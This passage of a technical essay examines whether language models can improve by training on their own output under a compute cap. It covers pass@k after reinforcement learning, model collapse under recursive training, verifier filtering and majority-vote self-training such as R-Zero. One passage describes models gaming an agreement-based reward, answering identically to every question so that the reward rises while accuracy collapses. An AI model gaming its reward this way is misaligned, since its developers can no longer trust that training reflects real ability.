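Most of the gain came without the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. That model scored 60.5% on MATH and 91.2% on GSM8K, so using it could add little on GSM8K, the easier test.

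How much a model gains also depends on its earlier training. Sun and colleagues compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model and found that the fitted α was 146.3 for the version closest to the base model and 16.0 for one that had gone through full post-training, including reinforcement learning. A developer who has post-trained a model thoroughly may already have most of the gains this kind of self-training can provide.

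### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards grades responses against an answer key instead of relying on the model's own judgement. Training can therefore reward a correct response to which the base model assigns low probability, but only if the model produces it during training.

The arithmetic of a common algorithm, GRPO, shows why. The training program samples a group of responses to one problem and gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. It then computes an advantage for each response,

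A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one response out of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures. Their formula gives 34% for a group of eight when the model solves the problem 5% of the time, and eight in a million when it solves it one time in a million.

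In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning extends what models can do. They compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics and programming tasks, across several model families and algorithms. The trained models did better when given one attempt or a few. With many attempts (128 to 1,024, according to *Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?*, a blog post about the study), the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them.

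Distillation had a different effect. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above their base models even at large k, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a blog post that borrows the paper's title. The teacher apparently taught the students solutions they could not find by themselves.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, even on a set of just two problems. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the easy problem to 95% but lowers the hard one to 0.01%, because both depend on the same weights and the model's responses have become less varied. Average pass@1 rises from 31% to about 48%. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%, because the model almost always solved the hard problem within 256 attempts before training and now does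 so only 2.5% of the time.

Cai and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as a baseline for their own method. They tested the models on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year. Some results show the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, and others show the reverse.

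| Model | Test | pass@1, before and after | pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 9.2% → 12.4% | 73.6% → 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 17.7% → 24.0% | 94.1% → 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 49.8% → 66.4% | 95.4% → 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 20.3% → 46.2% | 91.7% → 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 0.0% → 10.0% | 12.2% → 36.7% |

Across the 15 combinations of model and test, pass@256 rose in seven, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The average change was −0.5 percentage points, which the researchers present as a sign that ordinary reinforcement learning does little at large k. But the changes varied widely, with Qwen3-8B gaining about 14 points and Llama losing about 15. So the result of Yue and colleagues is common but does not hold for every model.

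### Longer training

One reply is that most runs are too short to show what reinforcement learning can do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, cite that claim as one side of an unresolved dispute, and their own experiments partly support each side.

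One study tracked how the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, changed during reinforcement learning on mathematics. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, and weakened features for the people, objects and units in the problems.

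The researchers then increased the strengthened features in the original model without training it. Its accuracy under strict marking, which requires a correct answer in the prescribed format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Under lenient marking, which ignores format, the change was modest. Much of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a format the grading program could read. Other studies may also count better formatting as a gain in accuracy if they start from a base model that formats its answers poorly and use only strict marking.

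When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting cannot explain this gain, so the longer run did make the model better at mathematics.

They also examined 29 GSM8K problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved 23.5% of the problems with one sample, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64, so it could already solve every one of them before reinforcement learning. With only 29 problems, though, the true share of fixed problems that the original model couldn't solve in 64 samples could be as high as about 10%.

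The two results are hard to combine because the 10.8-point gain seems to come from the Instruct model, while the test with 64 samples used the Math model. Nobody has shown that the Instruct model was unable to solve the problems behind the longer run's gain even with many attempts, so that gain may also be sharpening. GSM8K is also an easy test, and a model trained for mathematics would be expected to find most of the answers eventually.

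### A curriculum with a little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues concentrated on problems at the edge of what a model can solve. Their method repeats three steps:

- The researchers sample 256 solutions to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
- A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the student learns to imitate them.
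- Reinforcement learning follows on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than that of the base models. Across the five models, the number of test problems unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

Each model received between 60 and 103 teacher solutions, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, but the result does not show that a model can extend its range without a teacher. The researchers compared the full method only with the base models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so they cannot separate the teacher's contribution from that of the careful choice of problems. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning without any teacher solutions had the higher pass@256 on two of the three tests.

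The base scores are another reason for caution. One of the five models was a Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had already trained on output from its reasoning model R1. It solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, less than a third of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score. A limit on response length or a mismatch in answer format could have lowered its score, in which case some of the later gains might reflect adaptation to the test conditions.

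A capped developer might be able to do without the teacher by sampling more. The 256 failures show only that the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1.2%, as Cai and colleagues calculate. If that chance is 0.1%, about 3,000 attempts and an answer key would usually produce a correct solution to train on. If it is one in a million, the developer may not have enough compute to find a solution without the teacher.

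### What pass@k cannot show

A correct final answer does not prove correct reasoning, and lucky answers become more likely as k, the number of attempts, grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. On a question with four options, 50 random guesses almost always include the right answer. Huang and colleagues found that their models nearly always produced at least one correct answer in 50 samples, but three of their six tasks were multiple-choice and a fourth had true-or-false answers.

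The base model usually makes more varied guesses, so it is more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. Lucky guesses may therefore explain part of how it catches up with the trained model at large k. Cai and colleagues cite studies that grade the reasoning as well as the answer and find results more favourable to reinforcement learning.

Whether a model is "unable" to solve a problem, and so whether training has added an ability, also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts nearly any model would solve nearly any problem. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in ten, one could call that sharpening in principle, but in practice the model can now do something it could not do before.

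Pass@k also understates the value of reliability. A user with 256 different answers and no way to check them is hardly better off than a user with one. Gains in reliability compound over long tasks. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of 20-step tasks it completes rises from 12% to 82%. A compute-capped developer could sell that improvement even if the model's pass@256 stayed the same.

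Greater reliability on easy problems might also bring harder ones within range. Suppose a problem needs two ideas, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing each. Both appear together about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to use. If practice on simpler problems raises the chance of the first idea to 90%, the full solution appears about once in 1,100 attempts, often enough to find with repeated sampling. Repeated sharpening could then produce much more than a one-time gain. Like long self-play on formal proofs, this requires a checker that recognises the solution and a source of problems of intermediate difficulty.

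The curriculum experiment gives mixed evidence on how long this can continue. Cai and colleagues counted the training problems that each model could not solve in 256 attempts, before the first round and after each of the three. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 88 to 71, 58 and 48. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose slightly to 43 and 45, although the teacher supplied new solutions in every round.

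## Experiments on repeated training and model collapse

Most experiments on sharpening ran for only a few rounds. Over many generations, models usually get worse if each one learns only from the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In early collapse, the models lose the tails of the original data, meaning the rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, their outputs become narrow and bear little resemblance to what people wrote.

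### Three sources of error

The main cause of model collapse is finite sampling. Suppose a corpus of a million sentences mentions a village once. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly will mention the village once per million sentences on average, but there is a 37% chance that a given million sentences will omit it. If the next model trains only on that output, it cannot learn that the village exists. Neither can any later model, because by the data processing inequality a closed loop cannot recover lost information. The village could also appear three times by chance, and the next model would then mention it too often. But its frequency drifts with each generation, and eventually it reaches zero and stays there.

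If each generation's corpus is sampled from the previous one, a single sentence eventually fills the whole corpus. Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of a given sentence being the one that remains equals its original frequency. With a million sentences per generation, this would take on the order of a million generations, but rare sentences start to disappear in the first.

A second cause is limited expressiveness, which means that some models cannot represent the data however much of it they see. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks is highest in the valley between them, where there are few data points. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next generation's data come from a single bell curve, which another bell curve can match exactly.

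The third cause is imperfect fitting. Even with unlimited data and a large enough network, training may not find the best weights, and this can recur in every generation. The three errors also interact. A more expressive network can fit the real data more closely, but it can also fit the chance features of a particular sample.

### The bell curve worked through

The effect of sampling is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, which is defined by only its mean and variance. A program draws n numbers from the distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable), and repeats the process with the new distribution.

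The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, and the estimate comes out too small by σ²/n on average. The expected variance after one generation is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) × σ²,

and after t generations it is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 generations. With n = 1,000, about 90% remains. The loss becomes serious when the number of generations is comparable to the number of samples in each.

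Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%, so the variance shrinks in a typical run, while in a few runs it grows enough to keep the average constant. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, and by then its expected squared distance from its starting point equals the original variance.

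### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token, where a value of 34 is like choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

To make the next dataset, the researchers split the original text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. They then trained another model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five separate runs.

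Without any original data after the start, the models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The plotted averages range from about 35 to 60, still far better than the 115 of the model before fine-tuning. The decline was more visible in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In a second set of runs, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. Perplexity stayed below about 42, which the researchers call minor degradation. These runs also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not account for the whole difference.

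The researchers tested whether repetitive text caused the collapse by penalising repetition during generation. The penalty made performance worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original. Later generations of the model produced more and more text that the first model rated as highly probable, along with a growing number of sequences that the first model would never have produced.

The decline was probably steeper because the models generated text with beam search, which kept the five most promising continuations at each step and output the most likely one at the end. The theory assumes random sampling, whereas beam search removes variety by design. The experiment therefore combined collapse with a kind of sharpening in every generation.

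### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the bell-curve calculation and the harsher set of runs, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, where each new model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The first model learns from T real examples with noise of variance σ². Each later generation adds T examples that the latest model has labelled, with fresh noise. After n generations, the expected error is

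- with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n;
- with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds noise to what was already there. If the data accumulates instead, the i-th batch is 1/i of the data when it arrives, so it moves the weights 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. These factors never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64.

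Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain its advantage. A third scheme controls for this by growing the dataset at the same rate but taking all of it from the latest model. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
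| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The values are multiples of the first model's error. Keeping the old data (accumulation) prevents a severe decline in this setting, but no later model is better than the first.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for the bell curve by Kazdan and colleagues. When data accumulates across generations, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, which is 98% for n = 100.

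Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. They trained a new model from scratch for each generation. The table gives the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
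|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Every model got worse with replacement and slightly better with accumulation. Replacement with a growing dataset gave intermediate results, with a loss of 2.18 for the 9-million-parameter GPT-2 in the fourth generation. The low-temperature run, in which sampling favoured likely tokens, collapsed much faster, reaching a loss of 9.85 (a perplexity of about 19,000). That faster collapse supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the earlier result.

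The small gains under accumulation are weak evidence of self-improvement, because the later models trained for more steps. In control runs on a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories, which quadrupled the training text, lowered the loss to 2.28, while three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99. Repeating the original data therefore helped more than adding the model's own stories, and took less computation.

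The "real" data in this experiment, TinyStories, were also synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so keeping the original data meant keeping text from much stronger models. This does not affect the contrast between replacing and accumulating data.

Results varied more for other kinds of data. Accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight generations in a model that produces the shapes of drug molecules, but it only slowed the decline in a model that produces faces. Replacement eventually reduced the face model's output to essentially one face, while accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

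### Limits of keeping the original data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, dispute that mixing in real data solves the problem. They analyse one round of linear regression on a mixture in which a share p of the examples is synthetic. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between that rule's answers and the true ones. When the number of examples n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error is about

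σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at a floor of p²c² unless the synthetic share p also shrinks towards zero. The researchers conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can prevent larger datasets from helping. The formula supports this, but it also implies that the harm at 1% is tiny, because the floor is only one ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are equal, sampling noise remains the larger term until there are 10,000 examples per input. At a share of 50%, the floor is a quarter of c².

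Dohmatob and colleagues also tried giving the synthetic examples less weight. When real data are plentiful, the best weight is close to zero, which amounts to discarding them.

This does not contradict the accumulation result, because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four meanings in the literature and use the word for error that grows without limit over generations. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that stops falling as the dataset grows. A model can avoid the first kind of collapse and still have the second, which matters more to someone who wants models to keep improving.

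The evidence for a floor is weaker in language-model experiments than in theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on children's stories written by Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, mixed with stories that the small model had generated. The small model's own stories slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect progress to eventually plateau or at least become very slow, but their runs did not reach a plateau. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the theory as based on stylised models and the language experiments as simplistic.

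Dohmatob and colleagues also compared models of 124, 166 and 204 million parameters trained only on synthetic stories. The larger models did better when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse when trained on more than 30 billion. They explain this by saying that a larger model learns the errors in its data more faithfully once it has enough data, which would mean that making a model bigger does not protect it from those errors.

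*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes from a simple statistical model of language that training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse. If the original data remain in the mixture, the outcome depends on how much synthetic data the developer adds.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, note that accumulation prevents collapse only under regularity conditions on the model, citing Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025). In statistics, such conditions typically require that a model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that different parameters give noticeably different data. Small errors in the data then cause only small errors in the fit. Linear regression easily satisfies these conditions, but it is much less clear whether large neural networks do, because many different settings of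 their weights produce the same behaviour.

Zhang and Chen's own work concerns a failure that occurs before training. When there are thousands of possible inputs, analysts often keep only those that correlate best with the labels. If an earlier model supplied the labels, the inputs' ranking by correlation drifts, and a relevant input can fall below the cutoff. No later model can use that input, however well it is trained. The researchers observed this in a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant inputs still rank above the others in the pooled data, since a larger sample cannot correct a wrong ranking.

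### What a verifier changes

In all of these experiments, the next model learns from everything its predecessor wrote. Developers normally discard bad outputs first. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, add this step to linear regression. Their verifier has an approximate idea of the true weights θ*, namely that they lie within a distance r of a centre θ_c. It accepts a synthetic example with inputs x and label y if

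|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where σ_c allows for noise. The generating model receives only the accepted examples and never learns the centre or the radius. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes it stricter.

A version with a single unknown number shows how this works. Suppose the true value is 10 and a model trained on little data estimates 13. It generates many numbers around 13 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier, whose own estimate is about 11, accepts anything between 10 and 12. The average of the accepted numbers, which becomes the new estimate, is 11.49. The next two rounds give 11.14 and 11.04, and the estimate settles at 11.

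The error has fallen from 3 to 1, but it cannot fall further because the model's estimate now matches the verifier's. The same verifier would have made the model worse if it had started at 10.1, moving it to 10.75 in one round and then towards 11.

A more lenient verifier with the same centre, which accepts anything between 8 and 14, moves the estimate towards the same value more slowly. Starting from 13, the estimate moves to 12.71, 12.52 and 12.38. The lenient verifier accepts 84% of the numbers in the first round, compared with 16% for the strict one, so the strict verifier works faster but discards more output.

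Yi and colleagues prove both points in general. Repeated rounds converge to the verifier's centre, and the verifier's strictness affects how quickly they converge but not where. Whether a single round helps depends on two sources of error. One is random noise in the accepted examples, which shrinks in proportion to their number. The other comes from the verifier's bias and what remains of the first model's error. A round is therefore most useful when the starting model is poor, the verifier is nearly unbiased, and the developer can generate plenty of data.

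The researchers also tested the idea on handwritten digits, training an image generator on 500 real images and then retraining it 40 times on its own output. Its digits degenerated without filtering, but with filtering they ended up looking about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The additional information about digits came through the verifier, which Yi and colleagues describe as a human or a better model. This is difficult for a developer without a stronger teacher, because if the verifier is a copy of the starting model, its centre is where the model already is, and the theory predicts no gain.

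Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, assume a perfect verifier, more like an answer key than a judge, which knows the true answer to every question and accepts responses with an error of at most δ. They find that even with this verifier, stricter checking does not always help. If δ is very small, few responses pass, so the model has little to learn from. The responses that pass may also be mostly on questions the model already answered well.

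Some randomness in the responses also helps, because the verifier can then select those that land closer to the truth than the model's best guess. If the model always gave its best guess, the verifier could only accept or reject an answer the model already gives. When the threshold δ is well below the amount of randomness, the squared error left from earlier training is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the ratio of δ to that amount. Halving δ then cuts this part of the error about sixteenfold, provided enough responses still pass.

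This holds when training updates all the weights. Developers often save computation by updating only some of them, and errors in the frozen weights then limit the gain. In that case, the total error can fall and then rise as the checking gets stricter.

Sheen and Zhou show that the initial error shrinks by a constant factor with each round of full training if the threshold is strict enough. This agrees with Yi and colleagues, since a perfect verifier has no bias and is centred on the truth. Both analyses concern linear regression, where a model can reach the right answer through small adjustments. If a language model never produces a correct proof, even a perfect verifier has nothing to accept.

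### Selection that destroys diversity

A verifier can also cause collapse. Qiao and colleagues study verifiers that compare synthetic data with a narrow reference, such as the records of one hospital that sees only certain kinds of patients. Such a verifier keeps synthetic patients who resemble the hospital's own and rejects realistic ones who don't.

The researchers model this with the accumulating bell curve. In every generation, the program selects a fixed fraction of the new samples, those closest to a target u*, and adds them to all the earlier data. Accumulation without selection would preserve nearly all the variance, but selection moves the mean to u* and reduces the variance to zero, even though the original data remains. The original samples become an ever smaller share of the total, and each new batch is narrower than the data it came from.

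The variance falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of generations and ψ is a positive constant that can grow as selection gets stricter. If ψ were 0.5, the variance would fall about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the number of generations. This decline is much slower than the exponential loss under replacement, and most of it occurs early. In simulations with 200 samples per generation, the spread first dropped about as sharply as under replacement, then kept declining slowly over many generations.

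The proof assumes that the selection score has a single local peak and that the process starts near it. A verifier that accepts many different kinds of good output would not satisfy these assumptions. Qiao and colleagues accept that a reference covering the whole population would solve the problem in theory. In practice, they combine references from several institutions without sharing the underlying records, and report that this reduces the loss of diversity.

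The harm from narrowing depends on which kind of variety is lost. If a question has one correct answer, nothing is lost when all the accepted responses agree on it. But if the responses also converge on one method, that is a problem, because the model may need other methods for harder questions. A drop in pass@k after reinforcement learning could be a symptom of this loss of methods.

### How a capped developer's situation differs

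A capped developer still has the human corpus and has no reason to replace it. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an 8-billion-parameter model can train on about 21 trillion tokens. If the human corpus is 15 trillion tokens, every new model can train on all of it plus 6 trillion synthetic tokens. The synthetic share then stays at about 29% in each generation, whereas in the accumulation experiments it reached 75% by the fourth generation and would have kept rising. By the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, a 29% share would leave a floor of about 8% of c², and filtering could lower c².

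Pure accumulation is not possible under a compute cap because the dataset grows with each generation while the training budget stays fixed. Qiao and colleagues describe a variant that trains each model on a fixed-size sample of all the data collected so far. This variant reduced collapse in earlier experiments. A developer could also sample the human text more heavily than the rest.

There will also be few generations. Training a new model from scratch at the cap takes a large share of a developer's resources, so a sequence might run to ten or twenty models, each trained on trillions of tokens. Under the bell-curve formula, such a sequence would lose almost no variance. The main risk from finite sampling would be losing facts that appear only a few times, and the human text still contains those. Imperfect fitting and biased selection are more serious, because larger samples do not remove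 them.

The language models in these experiments had at most about 200 million parameters. Training the largest one in the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues for one generation took about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly three million times less than MIRI's limit. A better model writes text with fewer errors, which should slow the decline, but none of these studies tested this near that limit.

The experiments measure perplexity on human text, which reflects how closely a model imitates people, but a compute-capped developer wants useful abilities. For example, a chess program that stops imitating mediocre players becomes worse at predicting their moves but better at winning. Perplexity alone therefore cannot show whether a model has lost or gained useful abilities.

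Developers who train a model to improve its abilities select outputs for quality, so analyses of retraining on verified outputs describe their situation better than analyses of retraining on unfiltered ones. In those analyses of verified retraining, the model eventually converges to the verifier's judgements. Without a stronger model, the capped developer has to choose between a checker that is independent of the model, which exists only for some tasks, and the model's own judgement, which is available for all tasks but may share the errors it is supposed to catch.

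## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

A developer with no independent checker can use the model's grades of its own answers as the reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The model writes several responses to an instruction, grades them, and learns to prefer the ones it graded highest. Training changes the model's grading as well as its writing, so the standard can drift, as it did for the judge that ended up rejecting nearly everything. When questions have short answers, a simpler method is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer.

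### Training on majority votes

Majority-vote training uses the model's most common answer in place of an answer key and rewards the model for giving it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from five attempts is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 32% of the time. Training on majority answers therefore pushes the model towards whichever answer it already prefers. If each round of training made single answers as accurate as the previous round's majority answers, accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%, 81%, 95% and 99.9% over four rounds, or fall from 40% to 32%, 19%, 5% and 0.1%.

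Accuracy therefore cannot rise above the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is already correct. If that share is 70%, average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If it is half, accuracy stays at 50% while the model becomes certain of every answer. Real mathematics problems are usually more favorable because the model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but a common misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly.

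*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) as one of several studies in which gains stall or reverse when training continues. The 2025 study's reward makes an abrupt reversal possible because it depends only on agreement among the model's answers to a question, so a model that answers "1" to every question earns the maximum. Once a model starts to favour one answer regardless of the question, training reinforces the tendency, and the recorded reward keeps improving while accuracy collapses.

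### How R-Zero works

Majority voting removes the need for answers but still needs questions. *R-Zero* (2025) describes a system from Tencent that generates those too. A proposer and a solver start as copies of the same base model, and each round has four steps:

- The proposer writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each one several times.
- A program scores each question by how divided the solver's answers are, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) trains the proposer on the scores.
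- The improved proposer writes a new pool of questions. The program labels each with the solver's majority answer and discards questions on which agreement is too far from 50%.
- Reinforcement learning trains the solver, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

If p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the majority, the proposer's score for a question is

1 − 2|p − 1/2| − λ × (size of the question's cluster / size of the batch).

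The first part is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. At 90% agreement it is 0.2. The last term penalizes repetition. Without it, the proposer could keep rephrasing one suitable question, so the program groups questions with similar wording and lowers the scores of those in large groups. With λ = 1, a question in a group of 20 from a batch of 100 loses 0.2. Scores below zero count as zero, and questions in the wrong format also score zero.

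The formula measures agreement because nobody knows which answers are correct. But the proposer gets the most reward for questions that divide the solver, and majority labels are least trustworthy on those questions. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, judged by a strong model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, found a similar decline using human-verified answers. In a loop of this type without further guidance, 83% of the labels were right after one round and 65% after five. Some of this decline probably reflects harder questions rather than a worse solver, but either way the solver was learning from a growing share of wrong answers.

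The solver still improved at first. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues, who include several of R-Zero's developers, reran the method on two Qwen3 base models. Average accuracy over nine tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 41.9% to 48.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 53.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues got almost the same averages. The loop used no stronger model, though Qwen's developers may have used some to build the base models.

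Part of the smaller model's gain may not reflect better reasoning. Nearly a third of the gain comes from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, where the score rose from 72.6% to 90.6%. Wang and colleagues measured the same base model at 87.9% on GSM8K before training and 92.2% after R-Zero. The starting weights were identical, so the 15-point difference in starting scores must come from test conditions, such as the prompt or how answers were extracted. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, Yu and colleagues measured a gain of less than one point.

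### Fifteen rounds

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero and five other self-training methods on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds each, using the MATH problems. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in all six runs. The table shows three of the runs and the average. The three include a bare loop that the researchers built, with no question selection or reward shaping, and R-Diverse, which is designed to keep the generated questions varied.

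| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy after round 15 | Accuracy with early stopping (round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% | 47.9% (8) |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% | 48.4% (7) |
| Average of all six | 47.2% | 39.0% | 46.3% |

The paper's early analysis labels the run that peaked in round 4 "R-Zero", but its tables and appendices identify that run as the bare loop. R-Zero itself improved until round 9 and then lost about four points, a much milder decline than the bare loop's. The percentages are useful mainly for comparing rounds, because the paper's main results list R-Zero at 79% on MATH500.

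The bare loop graded answers against the true ones, so false majority labels cannot explain its collapse. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points in the run. Between the peak and round 15, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Sharpening also reduces variety, but it normally raises the success rate of single attempts, which fell by 14 points in this run.

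Wang and colleagues argue that the model eventually trains on text it would have written anyway, so further rounds only suppress correct but less common solutions. This explains the loss of variety better than it explains the large drop in single-attempt accuracy. Unsuitable training settings, such as too high a learning rate, could also have contributed. The same kind of loop peaked in round 5 with Llama-3.1-8B and in round 6 on programming problems, so the pattern was not confined to one model or subject.

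These results conflict with the solver-verifier gap model, in which self-training approaches a limit and stays there. They also suggest that such loops don't stop for lack of compute. Wang and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10^16 FLOP for one round of the bare loop on an 8-billion-parameter model. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow more than a million such rounds, but all six methods peaked within nine rounds.

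### Learnable information gain

A developer without an answer key cannot see accuracy fall. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the training data. After each round, they train a small separate model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. If ℓ(D) is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gives to each token of dataset D, the learnable information gain of round t is

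C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_(t−1)),

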